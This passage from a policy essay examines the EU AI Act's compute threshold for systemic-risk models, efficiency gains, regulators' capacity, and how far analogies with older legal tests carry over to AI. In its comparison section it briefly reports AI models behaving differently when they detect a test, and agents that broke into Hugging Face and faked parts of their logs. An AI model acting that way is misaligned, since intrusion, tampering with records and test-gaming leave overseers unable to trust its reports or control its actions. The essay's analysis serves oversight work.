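EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023. Since then, developers have found ways to get the same capability from less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that estimates the gain at roughly two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from three to 60 times a year.

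If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations to train in December 2023 needs 10^25/*g*³ three years later. That is one eighth of the threshold if *g* is 2, and less than a two-hundredth if *g* is 6. A developer could now train a model as capable as those the negotiators had in mind and stay far below the threshold.

These rates may not hold steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, an average of about 2.3 times a year. Most of it came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gains were much smaller for small training runs, perhaps only 20 times over the decade. If efficiency improves in jumps, and mostly for those who already have a lot of computing power, lowering the threshold by a fixed percentage each year would not match those gains.

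The threshold also does not count computing done after training. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes this gap and suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24.

#### Up or down?

Regulators' limited capacity is a reason to raise the threshold, despite the efficiency argument for lowering it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, reviewed twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They defend computing as the best proxy available because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it singles out the companies with the most money.

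Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The act compares each model with the most advanced ones, and since the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that follows them has to rise. But a model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack is still dangerous after a better model comes out. Anyone concerned about a fixed level of danger would want the threshold to fall, unless society's defences have improved.

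Raising the threshold would also help only briefly. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, close to the number it had found above 10^25 about eighteen months earlier. A higher threshold could also miss important models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that its successor, GPT-5, probably used less, although it did better on a range of tests. If both estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would not have created a presumption about GPT-5.

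Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 when the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on 2 August.

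*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point, about one for each model Epoch AI had counted a year earlier. With so few people, officials will struggle to examine rebuttals carefully or look for dangerous models below the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that scarce resources would turn the presumption into a cutoff in practice. The acid test had a similar weakness, because the rights it triggered were worth little to people no assessor had time to visit.

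### How far the comparison carries to AI

The older cases are most useful where a law addresses conduct or its effects. The FTC's 1983 test for deception applies unchanged to a chatbot's false claim, and a 1999 model law already covers contracts that an AI agent makes.

The comparison is weaker in other respects, starting with how quickly the subjects change. Brain death is much the same condition today as in 1968, so doctors have had decades to refine their tests. The 14-day limit went unchallenged for a quarter of a century. The EU's computing threshold looked dated before anyone could enforce it.

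AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which a comatose patient cannot do. A prisoner facing execution has a reason to score badly on an IQ test, but a court can compare the result with scores from school, as it could for Joseph Smith. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the record of its everyday work, which a regulator should trust more than its behaviour in an obvious test. That record also needs protection from tampering, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their logs.

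The most serious difference is that AI law lacks clear cases against which to test its criteria. Researchers could check blood alcohol limits against thousands of crashes, and psychologists can compare an IQ score with results from a large population. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI incidents that experts agree were near-catastrophes, so California officials have nothing to measure an incident against when deciding whether it "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

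Researchers can make up part of this deficit with repeated experiments, which can produce many clear cases of deception. Criteria that predict catastrophe will remain harder to calibrate than criteria that identify deception, because researchers cannot produce clear cases of catastrophe.

### Does the avoided concept come back?

Some critics think that drafters who avoid a difficult concept only pass it on to judges, and the cases offer plenty of evidence for this. Parliament defined an embryo as "a live human embryo", and the House of Lords later had to decide whether that definition covered a cloned one. American legislators left the tests for brain death to "accepted medical standards", and a Nevada court had to consider whose standards those were.

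About a third of the policies that Weitzel reviewed define AI partly by its resemblance to human intelligence. He expects such wording to discourage investment while companies wait for "philosophical decisions from the bench". American judges may face these questions more often now. As Aspen Digital notes, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, weakened federal agencies' power to interpret unclear definitions.

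The opposing view is that insisting on an answer first would have prevented useful laws. Warnock's committee could not agree on when a person begins. If Parliament had waited for agreement, British embryo research might have had no legal limit in 1990, or legislators might have banned it, as the House of Commons had voted to do five years earlier. The failed revision of the brain-death statute shows how trying to clarify vague wording can end an agreement that depended on it.

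The second view is stronger because courts usually face a much narrower question than the one the drafters avoided. The Nevada judges had to ask which medical guidelines counted as accepted, and they did not need a theory of death to do so. But a narrower question can still be urgent for the people involved, and drafters can often anticipate it. California's legislators did not need a theory of machine minds to write their clause on deception, but they could have specified whether it covers a model that misleads its developer unintentionally.
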